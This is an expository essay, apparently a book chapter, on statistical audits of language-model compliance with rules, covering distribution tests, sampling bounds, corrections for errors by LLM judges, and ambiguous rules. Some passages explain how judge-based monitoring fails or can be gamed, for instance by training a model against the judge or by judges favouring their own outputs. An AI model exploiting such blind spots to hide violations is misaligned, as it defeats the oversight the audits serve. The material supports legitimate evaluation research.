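*Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (Goldreich and Ron, 2023) uses a distance that never exceeds the total variation distance. It is the least total change needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability p from one string to another counts as p times the share of positions at which the two strings differ. If two models each always give one fixed 100-character answer, and the two answers differ in a single character, their total variation distance is 1 but this distance is 0.01. The tester's query count includes only the positions it reads, and it doesn't have to read whole strings. If q queries are enough to test whether a single string has some property to within error ε/2, then about q/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors,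 are enough to test whether every string from the distribution has it to within error ε. Testing whether two distributions on at most m strings are identical takes about m^(2/3)/ε³ queries.

These savings suit DNA sequences, the paper's own example, better than chat answers. An auditor who has paid to generate an answer can read all of it at almost no extra cost, and m is enormous for free text. The distance also tracks meaning poorly. Swapping two parties' names in a long answer changes few characters but reverses its slant. Adding one word at the start shifts every later character, so two equivalent answers look far apart. Goldreich and Ron's framework allows other distances between strings, such as edit distance, but that would fix only the second problem, so a pass still supports only a claim about wording.

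### Tests on samples of text

Gao and colleagues keep the question of equality but give up the promise to detect every difference. The auditor sends the same prompts to the two systems and scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity across samples).

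If the two systems are the same, answers are as similar across the samples as within them, and the statistic should be close to zero. To judge how large a value would be surprising, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the statistic each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. The same test can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

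A rejection is good evidence that two systems differ, but it doesn't show that the difference matters. More than half of the time, the test detected a change in how a model continued Wikipedia articles after only one pass of light training on computer code. A failure to reject is weaker evidence that two systems are the same. In a harder version of the task, which compared characters because different models use different tokens, the test detected an 8-bit compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

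This test misses some differences no matter how large the sample. Suppose one model answers "Left good" half the time and "Right bad" the other half, while a second model answers "Left bad" or "Right good" equally often. The two models have opposite slants and no answer in common, but each word is equally frequent at each position in both, so the expected value of the statistic is exactly zero. Real answers are longer and would probably contain some difference that the test can detect. Other similarity measures are guaranteed to separate any two distributions given enough samples, but they had less power in small samples. The simplest of them counts exact matches between whole answers, and a small sample may contain none.

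Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare meanings instead of tokens. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, draws k answers to a prompt and k to an altered version of it. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the answer's meaning. It then compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and altered ones. The p-value again comes from shuffling the answers.

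In one test, Rauba and colleagues asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. The roles "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" shifted GPT-4's answers significantly. Four medical roles did not, and neither did "child" or "robot from the future", though one would expect those two to. An auditor could test the political rule the same way, by adding a sentence about the user's party to the prompt. Rauba and colleagues caution that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift under the chosen similarity measure, not that the distributions are identical. They also found that the p-values and effect sizes were generally sensitive to the choice of embedding. If an embedding places "vote for it" close to "vote against it", the test may miss the change the auditor cares about. An auditor who tries 20 prompt alterations should require a p-value of at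 most 0.0025 for each to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

Bun and colleagues have the auditor state explicitly what to look for by fixing a family F of yes-or-no questions about an answer, which they call distinguishers. The "fooling distance" between two distributions is the largest difference, over all questions in F, between their probabilities of a yes. If F contains every possible question, this is the total variation distance. If F has VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough to test whether an unknown distribution equals a known one, regardless of how many strings there are.

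For a finite list of questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size. Estimating one rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 738 answers. Doing the same for 1,000 features at once, such as whether the answer names a party or recommends a vote, takes 2,120. The increase is small because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. If the test finds no difference, the auditor can conclude that none of the listed questions separates the two distributions by more than the stated margin. The token and embedding tests don't support such a conclusion, and this one doesn't extend to questions that aren't on the list. Bun and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of samples is enough against all distinguishers computable by circuits of a given polynomial size, although searching through so many of them may take far too long.

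### One verdict per answer

The smallest useful family contains only the question of whether an answer breaks the rule. We assume for now that the judge always answers it correctly and that the rule has only one reading. The verdict is then yes exactly when the answer breaks the rule, which happens for prompt x with probability p(x), the per-prompt violation probability. The violation rate p is the average of p(x) over prompts.

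The auditor draws n prompts, takes k answers to each, and reports the share of flagged answers, p̂. How precise is this? For a fixed prompt, the share of flags among k independent answers has mean p(x) and variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/k. The prompt is itself random, so the variance of p(x) from one prompt to the next adds to the average of this within-prompt variance. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the sum by n:

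Var(p̂) = Var(p(x))/n + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(nk).

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) derive this formula for benchmark scores in *Beyond the Singular*, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls its two parts data variance and prediction variance. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. With one answer per prompt (k = 1), the two parts always add up to the ordinary binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, regardless of their relative sizes.

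The split decides whether repetition is worth paying for. Compare the two ways of reaching a violation rate of 2% mentioned earlier: a model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt, and one that always fails on one prompt in fifty. The standard error of p̂, in percentage points, is:

| What the auditor collects | Every prompt fails 2% of the time | One prompt in fifty always fails |
|---|---|---|
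| 1,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 prompts, ten answers each | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For the second model, nine thousand extra answers to the same prompts buy nothing. New prompts help in both cases, so an auditor with a fixed budget of answers and free prompts should never repeat one. (If the claim concerns only these 1,000 prompts and no wider distribution, the first term of the formula drops out, and one answer each measures the second model exactly.)

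Real models fall in between. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompt templates. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

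These figures come from a low temperature setting of 0.3, which makes a model's choice of words less random. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7 and found more variation within prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B on the 756 problems of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, 50 answers per problem gave a standard error of 1.0 points, while one random answer per problem would give about 1.65. Neither study measured rule violations, so an auditor would have to measure how much the verdicts for a given rule vary within prompts.

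Prompts can cost money, since someone may have to write and check them. If a prompt costs c₁ and an answer costs c₂, the best number of answers per prompt is √[(c₁/c₂) × E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/Var(p(x))]. On Zhou and colleagues' data, repeating prompts becomes worthwhile when a new prompt costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer.

A better reason to repeat each prompt at least once is that an auditor can't tell the two models in the table apart from single answers. With two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the auditor should expect both answers to be flagged on about 20 prompts if the model's failures are concentrated, and on 0.4 if they are spread out. The difference matters considerably to users. Someone who asks the same question 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one violation from the spread-out model, whatever the question, but gets none from the other model unless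 the question is one it fails on.

The auditor also has to sample the way the deployed product does. Some evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so makes every p(x) either 0 or 1. A prompt that produces a violation in 2% of random samples will usually show no violation under greedy decoding. On MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with random sampling.

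### Bounds for a single prompt

Sometimes the claim concerns one prompt, such as a question many voters are likely to ask. An outside auditor can sample answers to it repeatedly and apply the 3/m rule, so 3,000 answers with no violations give an upper bound of 0.1% on p(x). The lower bound stays at zero until the auditor finds a violation.

Auditors with access to the model's internals can avoid sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on p(x) that are certain, with no δ. Its program builds a tree of possible answers, starting from the empty one. At each step it picks the most likely sequence it hasn't processed. If the sequence is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is a complete answer, a deterministic judge labels it compliant or violating. Suppose the program has found compliant answers with a total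 probability of 60% and violating ones with a total of 25%. Then p(x) lies between 25% and 40%, whatever the remaining answers are.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, with 300 adversarial prompts for each task. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, on prompts meant to elicit toxic text, the lower and upper bounds on p(x) averaged 68% and 97%. The program certified that p(x) exceeds 10% for 281 of the 300 prompts, while a sampling baseline with the same limit on model runs certified 52. On insecure code, the program certified only about 1.2 times as many risky prompts as the baseline across the five models. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes.

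Outside auditors are at less of a disadvantage than this comparison implies. The baseline also produces bounds that hold with certainty, but it does so by adding up the exact probabilities of the different answers it draws, which is a slow way to learn about p(x). BEAVER used about 595 model runs per prompt on Gemma, about as many as it takes to generate 19 answers at the maximum length of 32 tokens. If 16 of 19 sampled answers broke the rule, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 60% to 97%. This is only slightly wider than BEAVER's interval and requires no internal access, though it has a 5% chance of being wrong.

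Sampling is at a disadvantage when probabilities are very small. Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree but steer towards harmful answers, using a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless text. In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2 3B for bomb ingredients and allowed 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0 produced no harmful answer, which gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search proved that this probability is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, so it would be false to claim that the model never gives such an answer. The method gives no upper bound, so it can't show that a prompt is safe.

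Neither method can be used in a black-box audit, because BEAVER needs next-token probabilities and the search by Nazeri and colleagues also needs internal activations. Either the models must be open or the developer must run the program. Both were tested only on short answers, of at most 32 tokens for BEAVER and 128 for the search. Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. That is reasonable for a list of dangerous ingredients but wrong for the political rule, because an answer that sets out one side's case may go on to set out the other's. BEAVER avoids this problem by judging complete answers.

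BEAVER's results can also support a claim about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random, counted those with a certified p(x) above 10%, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for their share. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the share is at least 14% with 95% confidence. This share is not the violation rate. A black-box auditor can approximate the share by sampling each prompt repeatedly, but needs 29 clean answers to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a single prompt's p(x) is 10% or more.

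### What one bit leaves out

Yes-or-no verdicts discard severity and direction. A faint lean and a full campaign speech both count as 1, whether they favour the left or the right. A model with occasional slips in both directions can therefore have the same violation rate as a model with a consistent bias. The auditor can repair this by asking the judge for more than one bit, such as whether each answer favours the left, the right or neither, and splitting δ among the resulting estimates. This requires few extra samples, for the same reason that auditing a thousand features requires less than three times as many samples as auditing one.

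Judging answers one at a time also misses violations that consist of a difference between answers. If the assistant writes a joke about one party's leader but politely declines to write one about the other's, each answer may comply when read alone. To detect such violations, the auditor has to draw matched pairs of prompts, show the judge both answers, and count each pair as one draw. The coin-flip statistics then apply as before.

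Two models can have the same violation rate even if their text differs in every other way, so equal rates are weak evidence that the models are alike. A difference in rates does prove that the models differ, because it can't exceed the total variation distance between their output distributions.

An auditor who keeps the transcripts can recover much of the lost information. A new judge can then apply a different rule to the old answers without new queries. The usual guarantee holds if the auditor chose that rule without looking at those answers. If the idea for the rule came from reading them, the auditor needs new answers to test it on.

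## Judges that sometimes label answers wrongly

The intervals so far hold for the violation rate only if the judge is always right. Suppose the rule is clear and every answer has a correct label, but the judge sometimes assigns the wrong one. (Judges can also disagree because the rule's wording is vague, which is a different problem.) Some of the 20 flags in the running example may be false alarms, and some of the 980 answers that passed may be violations.

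### Random errors and malicious errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied PAC learning with a mild kind of error, where each label flips independently with the same probability η, and η is below one half. A function with true error d then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + d(1 − 2η). That rate is lowest when d = 0, so the right function still fits best on average, and the learner only needs enough examples to tell it from the bad ones. For a finite class H, their argument gives a sufficient number of

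(2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²))·ln(2|H|/δ).

The learner doesn't have to know η, because the formula works with any upper bound on η below one half. Learning is still possible when some labels are wrong, but it takes many more prompts. In the earlier example with a million possible models, 340 prompts were enough with perfect labels. The formula gives about 22,000 if 10% of labels flip and about 350,000 if 40% do.

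Learning guarantees are weaker when errors are malicious. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, analyses a model in which an adversary replaces each example, with some fixed probability, by anything it chooses. The adversary knows the target and the learner's internal state. For a very wide range of classes, no learner can guarantee an error of ε once the replacement probability reaches ε, however many examples it sees.

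Random labelling errors shift the violation rate an auditor measures, although they leave a learner's ranking of functions intact. If a judge gets a random 1% of labels wrong, a model that never breaks the rule appears to break it 1% of the time. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, so the auditor has to know how often the judge errs. Even knowing that wouldn't be enough if an adversary could choose the verdicts on up to 1% of answers, because a flag rate of 2% would then be compatible with any violation rate from 1% to 3%.

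### Correcting the flag rate

Real judges rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often, so two numbers are needed to describe one. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags an answer that breaks the rule. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes an answer that complies, and 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate. The flag rate f then has two parts, one from violations and one from compliant answers:

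f = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for the violation rate gives

p = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is a standard tool for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that act as judges. The correction requires Se + Sp to exceed 1, which means the judge flags a higher share of violations than of compliant answers.

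In the running example f is 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected rate is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. Roughly half of the 20 flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed about one violation. With a specificity of 0.97, the estimate is −1.1%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of compliant answers should produce about 30 flags even if every answer were compliant, but this one produced 20. Lee and colleagues set such negative estimates to zero. An auditor should also suspect that the specificity figure doesn't apply to these answers, because if it did, so few flags would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

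An error in the judge's assumed specificity shifts the estimated violation rate far more than an equal error in its assumed sensitivity. If the auditor has the specificity wrong by one percentage point, the estimate moves by (1 − p)/(Se + Sp − 1), which is 1.1 points here, as large as the violation rate itself. The same error in sensitivity moves it by p/(Se + Sp − 1), or 0.013 points.

The earlier exact interval of 1.2% to 3.1% contradicted a developer's claim of at most 1%. After the correction for the judge's errors, the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3% even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly, so it no longer contradicts the claim.

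### The price of knowing the false-positive rate

To estimate the false-positive rate, the auditor has people identify compliant answers and counts how many of those answers the judge flags. Suppose the judge flags 1% of them. The table gives the exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate and the resulting range of violation rates, with the flag rate held at 2% and sensitivity at 0.90.

| Compliant answers checked | False flags | False-positive rate | Corrected violation rate |
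|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0 to 2.2% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% | 0 to 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.2% to 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.9% to 1.3% |

So it takes about a thousand human-checked compliant answers to show that the model breaks the rule at all. But people who check a thousand random answers also find about 11 violations at this rate. Those labels alone, with no judge, give an interval of 0.6% to 2.0%, slightly narrower than the one in the table.

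Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has a lower variance than human labels alone, given unlimited free verdicts from the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, the violation rate has to be above about 1.0%. If both are 95%, it has to be above 6.3%, and if both are below about 85%, the judge never helps. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

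Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive the matching condition for a pass-or-fail test in *Noisy but Valid*. Their test converts the limit on the violation rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lowers the flag limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the error rates above, a 5% limit on violations becomes a 5.45% limit on flags before that allowance. They warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as they are here.

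### Getting more out of the same human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, though they also carry information about the violation rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them for both. It starts from the judge's flag rate on the large sample and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label on the small human-labeled sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels less well.

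Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach. Their formulas, applied to the running example, show how many random answers people have to check to estimate a violation rate of 1.1% to within half a point, with unlimited verdicts from the judge:

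| Method | Human-checked answers |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | about 2,100 |
| Human labels alone | about 1,700 |
| PPI | about 1,700 |
| PPI++ | about 940 |

These are large-sample figures, and 940 answers would contain only about ten violations, so the last one is optimistic.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people had checked 20, 100 or 200. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true rate far less than 90% of the time, while the corrected ones contained it close to 90% of the time or more. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. With the worst judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. On real Chatbot Arena votes, Rogan–Gladen intervals spanned 76 to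 96 percentage points, too wide to be useful, while PPI++ intervals spanned 27 to 30. The ordering of the methods is convincing, but the simulations tested no true rate below 10%, so they provide little evidence about how the intervals behave at 1%.

A third approach accepts a little bias in return for less variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) first uses the human-checked answers to compute a plausible range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate. It then finds the violation rate, and the judge's error rates within those ranges, that make all the observed labels most likely. On a dataset of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence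 reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues also prove that if the auditor fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however much data arrives. When violations are rare, most of that bias comes from the false-positive rate. In practice, the method uses ranges estimated from the same human labels, which their theory doesn't cover. The method may well give an auditor the best single estimate, but it doesn't yet give a guaranteed bound.

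### Rechecking the flags

When violations are rare, a simpler way to deal with false positives is to have people recheck every flag. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 answers and flags 200, and people confirm 100 of those. The exact interval for the rate of confirmed violations is 0.8% to 1.2%. Violations the judge missed can only make the true rate higher, so the auditor can state that the violation rate is at least 0.8%. This method requires 200 human labels here and no estimate of the judge's specificity.

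An upper bound must also include the violations the judge missed. If people check 1,000 random unflagged answers and find one violation, missed violations add at most about 0.6 points, so the violation rate is at most about 1.8%.

An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity can sometimes confirm a developer's limit on the violation rate without rechecking any answers. False flags only raise the flag rate f, so the violation rate can't exceed f divided by the sensitivity, f/Se. In the original audit of 1,000 answers, f was at most 3.1%. If the judge caught 27 of 30 known violations, its sensitivity is at least 73% and the violation rate is at most 4.2%, which supports a developer's claim of at most 5%. If it caught 9 of 10, its sensitivity could be as low as 55%, and the bound rises to 5.5%, which is too high to support the claim. To refute a developer's limit, the auditor needs the judge's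 specificity or rechecked flags.

### Error rates that don't carry over

Every correction assumes that what the human-checked answers show about the judge also holds for the audited answers. This assumption can fail in two ways, and the methods differ in which one they tolerate.

The two sets may contain different shares of violations. An auditor who wants to measure sensitivity might build a calibration set that is half violations, since a random sample contains so few. Rogan–Gladen still works with such a set because it uses only the judge's error rates on each type of answer, but PPI becomes biased. With the judge from the running example, the PPI correction would be +4.5 points, giving an estimated violation rate of 6.5% instead of 1.1%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased when the true rates in the two sets differed.

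Rogan–Gladen also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the audited answers. If specificity was 0.99 on the calibration set but is 0.98 on the audited answers, a model that never breaks the rule gets an estimated violation rate of 1.1%. Chen and colleagues found signs of such instability when two judges compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 for comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only 40 to 50 human-labelled comparisons, so part of the spread is noise. Still, an auditor shouldn't apply a judge's error rates from a published benchmark to a new model.

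Correcting for a judge's mistakes is especially hard when they are correlated with the audited model's own. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite evidence that language models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. If the judge and the assistant learned from similar data, and both treat one party's slogans as neutral description, the judge might catch 90% of other models' violations but only 45% of the assistant's. The corrected estimate would still be 1.1%, but the true rate would be 2.3%. A developer could unintentionally cause a similar problem by training the model against the same judge, because training would remove the violations that the judge catches and leave the others. The judge's errors would then be closer to the malicious kind.

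Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly flag 3% of compliant answers, independently of each other, a majority vote wrongly flags about 0.3%. If they all wrongly flag the same answers, the vote still wrongly flags 3%.

Auditors can repair the guarantee by drawing the human-checked answers at random from the audit itself. The sample then represents the audit in both the judge's error rates, whatever their cause, and the share of violations. But auditors need new human labels for every model and every rule, and again after each update, so they can't save money by reusing a calibration set. The repair also relies on people noticing what the judge misses. Feng and colleagues point out that a certificate of this kind inherits any bias in the human labels.

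### A judge no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save when humans check a random sample of answers. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, no unbiased method can use n human labels to get a more precise estimate than n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give without the judge, even with unlimited verdicts. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.45, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is equivalent to at most about 1.8 human labels alone.

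Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model succeeds at its task, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. They have in mind new models that are more capable than any available judge. In a compliance audit, "success" means complying, so the theorem applies whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model breaks the rule. If the model breaks the rule in 1% of its answers, the limit applies to a judge that is right 99% of the time, however intelligent it is. A judge that makes mistakes a tenth as often as the model breaks the rule could make each human label worth up to 20 labels, but at that 1% rate it could make only about one mistake per thousand answers.

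High agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful. The judge in the running example is right on 98.9% of answers, but a judge that never flags anything has the same accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%, there are cases where the judge's verdicts save no human labels.

In the paper's experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts doubled the value of the human labels only when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, it also slightly more than doubled the labels' value for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4 less than doubled their value for every model it judged. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge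 compares with the audited model, and both have improved since.

A weak judge can also rank models in the wrong order. If the judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every audited model is right whenever the judge is, the models' scores differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong. Correct answers to those questions lose marks, so the ranking is exactly reversed. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, got the order of the ten best models badly wrong. An audit for false statements could fail in this way, since a judge that doesn't know a fact may flag the correct answer. An audit for political one-sidedness is probably safer, because a judge can spot a one-sided answer without knowing more than the model does.

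Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies when people label a uniformly random sample. Rechecking the answers the judge flagged avoids this limit, because people then look where violations are most likely. They therefore need to check only a few answers to prove that a model breaks the rule. Rechecking helps much less with an upper bound on the violation rate, because the missed violations are scattered among thousands of unflagged answers and the judge's labels don't show where they are.

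## Rules that admit more than one reading

The corrections for a judge's mistakes assume that every answer has a correct label, which a careful person could supply. Some answers may have no such label under the rule against arguing for one side of a contested political question. Suppose a user asks for the strongest case for rent control and the assistant writes it. On a lenient reading, the assistant follows the rule because it carried out a request and didn't take a side itself. On a strict reading, any one-sided text on a contested question breaks the rule. Two people can read the rule and the answer carefully and still disagree about the label.

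Suppose the judge flagged 20 of the 1,000 answers under the lenient reading and would have flagged 100 under the strict one, including those 20. Suppose also that it applies either reading without error. The 20 flags then catch every violation under the lenient reading but only a fifth of those under the strict one, so the judge's sensitivity is either 100% or 20%. Human labels can't settle which figure is right, because the labelers also have to pick a reading.

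*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways a term can be indeterminate. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, like "tall", has one meaning but no sharp boundary. The political rule has both problems. "Arguing for" a side is ambiguous because it can mean advocating that side or writing advocacy on request. "Contested" is vague because no particular amount of public disagreement makes a question contested. A definition can remove the ambiguity, but some borderline cases will remain.

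### Why more labels don't reveal the reading

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) extends PAC learning to tasks described in ordinary language and labelled by a language model. The model and its prompt are fixed, and the model gives each possible label a probability. A label is admissible for an input if its probability is at least τ, a threshold that the analyst sets below one half. At τ = 0.2, a comment that the model labels toxic with probability 0.7 and safe with probability 0.3 has two admissible labels. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it has one. The overlap share D is the probability that a randomly drawn input has two or more admissible labels.

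In Anahtarci's example, the task description is "label the comment toxic (1) or safe (0)", with no mention of sarcasm. The writer may have meant to flag only literal insults, or sarcastic attacks as well. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is safe under the first reading and toxic under the second. If the model takes the comment as a sarcastic attack and labels it toxic, it would give the same label whichever reading the writer intended, because the description is its only information about the writer's intent. Anahtarci calls this kind of supervision target-blind, meaning that the distribution of labels is the same whichever reading is intended.

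It follows that a learner who gets its labels from such a model has a minimum error that no amount of data removes:

1. Let f₁ give every input its most probable label. Let f₂ give the second most probable label wherever that label is admissible, and agree with f₁ elsewhere. Both functions use only admissible labels, and they disagree on exactly a share D of inputs.
2. Take any function h that a learner might return. Where f₁ and f₂ disagree, h matches at most one of them. The error of h measured against f₁ and its error measured against f₂ therefore add up to at least D.
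3. The labels have the same distribution whether f₁ or f₂ is the intended function, so the learner's output does too. The two expected errors also add up to at least D.
4. The larger of them is at least D/2.

The argument does not depend on the number of labelled examples, so the bound holds at every sample size. It is also exact for these two functions, since a learner that ignores the data and tosses a coin between the two labels has an error of D/2 against either. If an input has k admissible labels, a uniformly random choice among them is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Anahtarci proves that the average of this probability over inputs is the lowest achievable worst-case error over all admissible labellings.

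In the earlier argument about two models that agree on every query the auditor made, the auditor lacked the prompts that would have told them apart. This argument is similar, except that the learner could have a label for every possible input and still not know which function was intended.

An auditor who wants only a violation rate has a similar problem. If the rate is 2% under one reading and 10% under the other, the single estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 6%, which is off by 4 percentage points under either reading.

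### The audit of a small judge

An auditor can estimate the overlap share without knowing any correct labels. The auditor draws N inputs, finds the share with two admissible labels, subtracts Hoeffding's margin and halves the result. This gives a certified lower bound on the worst-case error.

Anahtarci did this for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, as a content moderator on 100 deliberately borderline comments. With the first wording of the prompt and τ = 0.2, 29% of the comments had two admissible labels. The margin at 90% confidence is 12.2 points, so the certified floor is 8.4%. The floor falls from 16.4% at τ = 0.1 to 3.9% at τ = 0.3 and zero at τ = 0.4. Two control tasks with exact rules, such as labelling a text "long" if its length exceeds 10, gave a floor of zero at every threshold, as they should.

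A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave a certificate of zero. The task was as open to interpretation as before, but with the new wording the model put nearly all its probability on one label. A certificate of zero is therefore no evidence that a rule is clear. Someone who wanted a rule to look clear could also try several wordings and keep one that gives zero.

The floor also need not hold for any policy a person would actually hold, because a function that picks an admissible label for each comment can follow one interpretation on the first comment and another on the second. To test whether the floor carries over to real interpretations, Anahtarci wrote a narrow policy that removes only explicit threats, slurs and targeted abuse, and a broad one that also removes veiled harassment likely to escalate personal harm. The model then labelled 100 fresh comments under each policy. For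 the floor to carry over, these labels should almost always have been among those the model found admissible under the original prompt, but they fell outside that set on 24% of comments for the narrow policy and 36% for the broad one. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the floor for these two policies. After allowing for sampling error, it shows only that their floor is within 49 points of the original one.

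The 8.4% is therefore a limit on labelling error relative to one model, one prompt, one threshold and one set of comments, so a new model or prompt needs a new audit. It doesn't measure how much people would disagree about the rule.

An auditor who has explicit policies doesn't need admissible labels, because Step 2 of the proof works for any two functions. The model's labels under the narrow and broad policies differed on 76% of the fresh comments. Subtracting the same margin and halving gives an error floor of about 32% for a learner that doesn't know which policy applies. This floor is far more useful, but it still depends on how this model applies each policy, and ordinary comments would surely produce less disagreement than borderline ones.

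The method needs the judge's label probabilities. With three sampled labels per comment instead, the certified floor was zero in every run, and Anahtarci estimates that a positive floor would take roughly 877 samples per comment. Needing the judge's probabilities is less of an obstacle than needing the audited model's internals, because auditors choose the judge and can pick an open one.

### Disagreement over published specifications

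Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, measured how much capable judges differ in their reading of a real specification. They generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They then gave three judges OpenAI's complete specification and asked whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. A judge could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous", and the researchers counted the last two as flags.

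Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, but they would have agreed on about 52% if they had flagged at random at the same average rate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read through cases and attribute most of the disagreement between judges to different interpretations of the text rather than ordinary mistakes. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. In another case, the assistant used a made-up example to explain how a bank might score loan applications.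 Here o3 judged the explanation to be financial advice without the required disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as an educational example.

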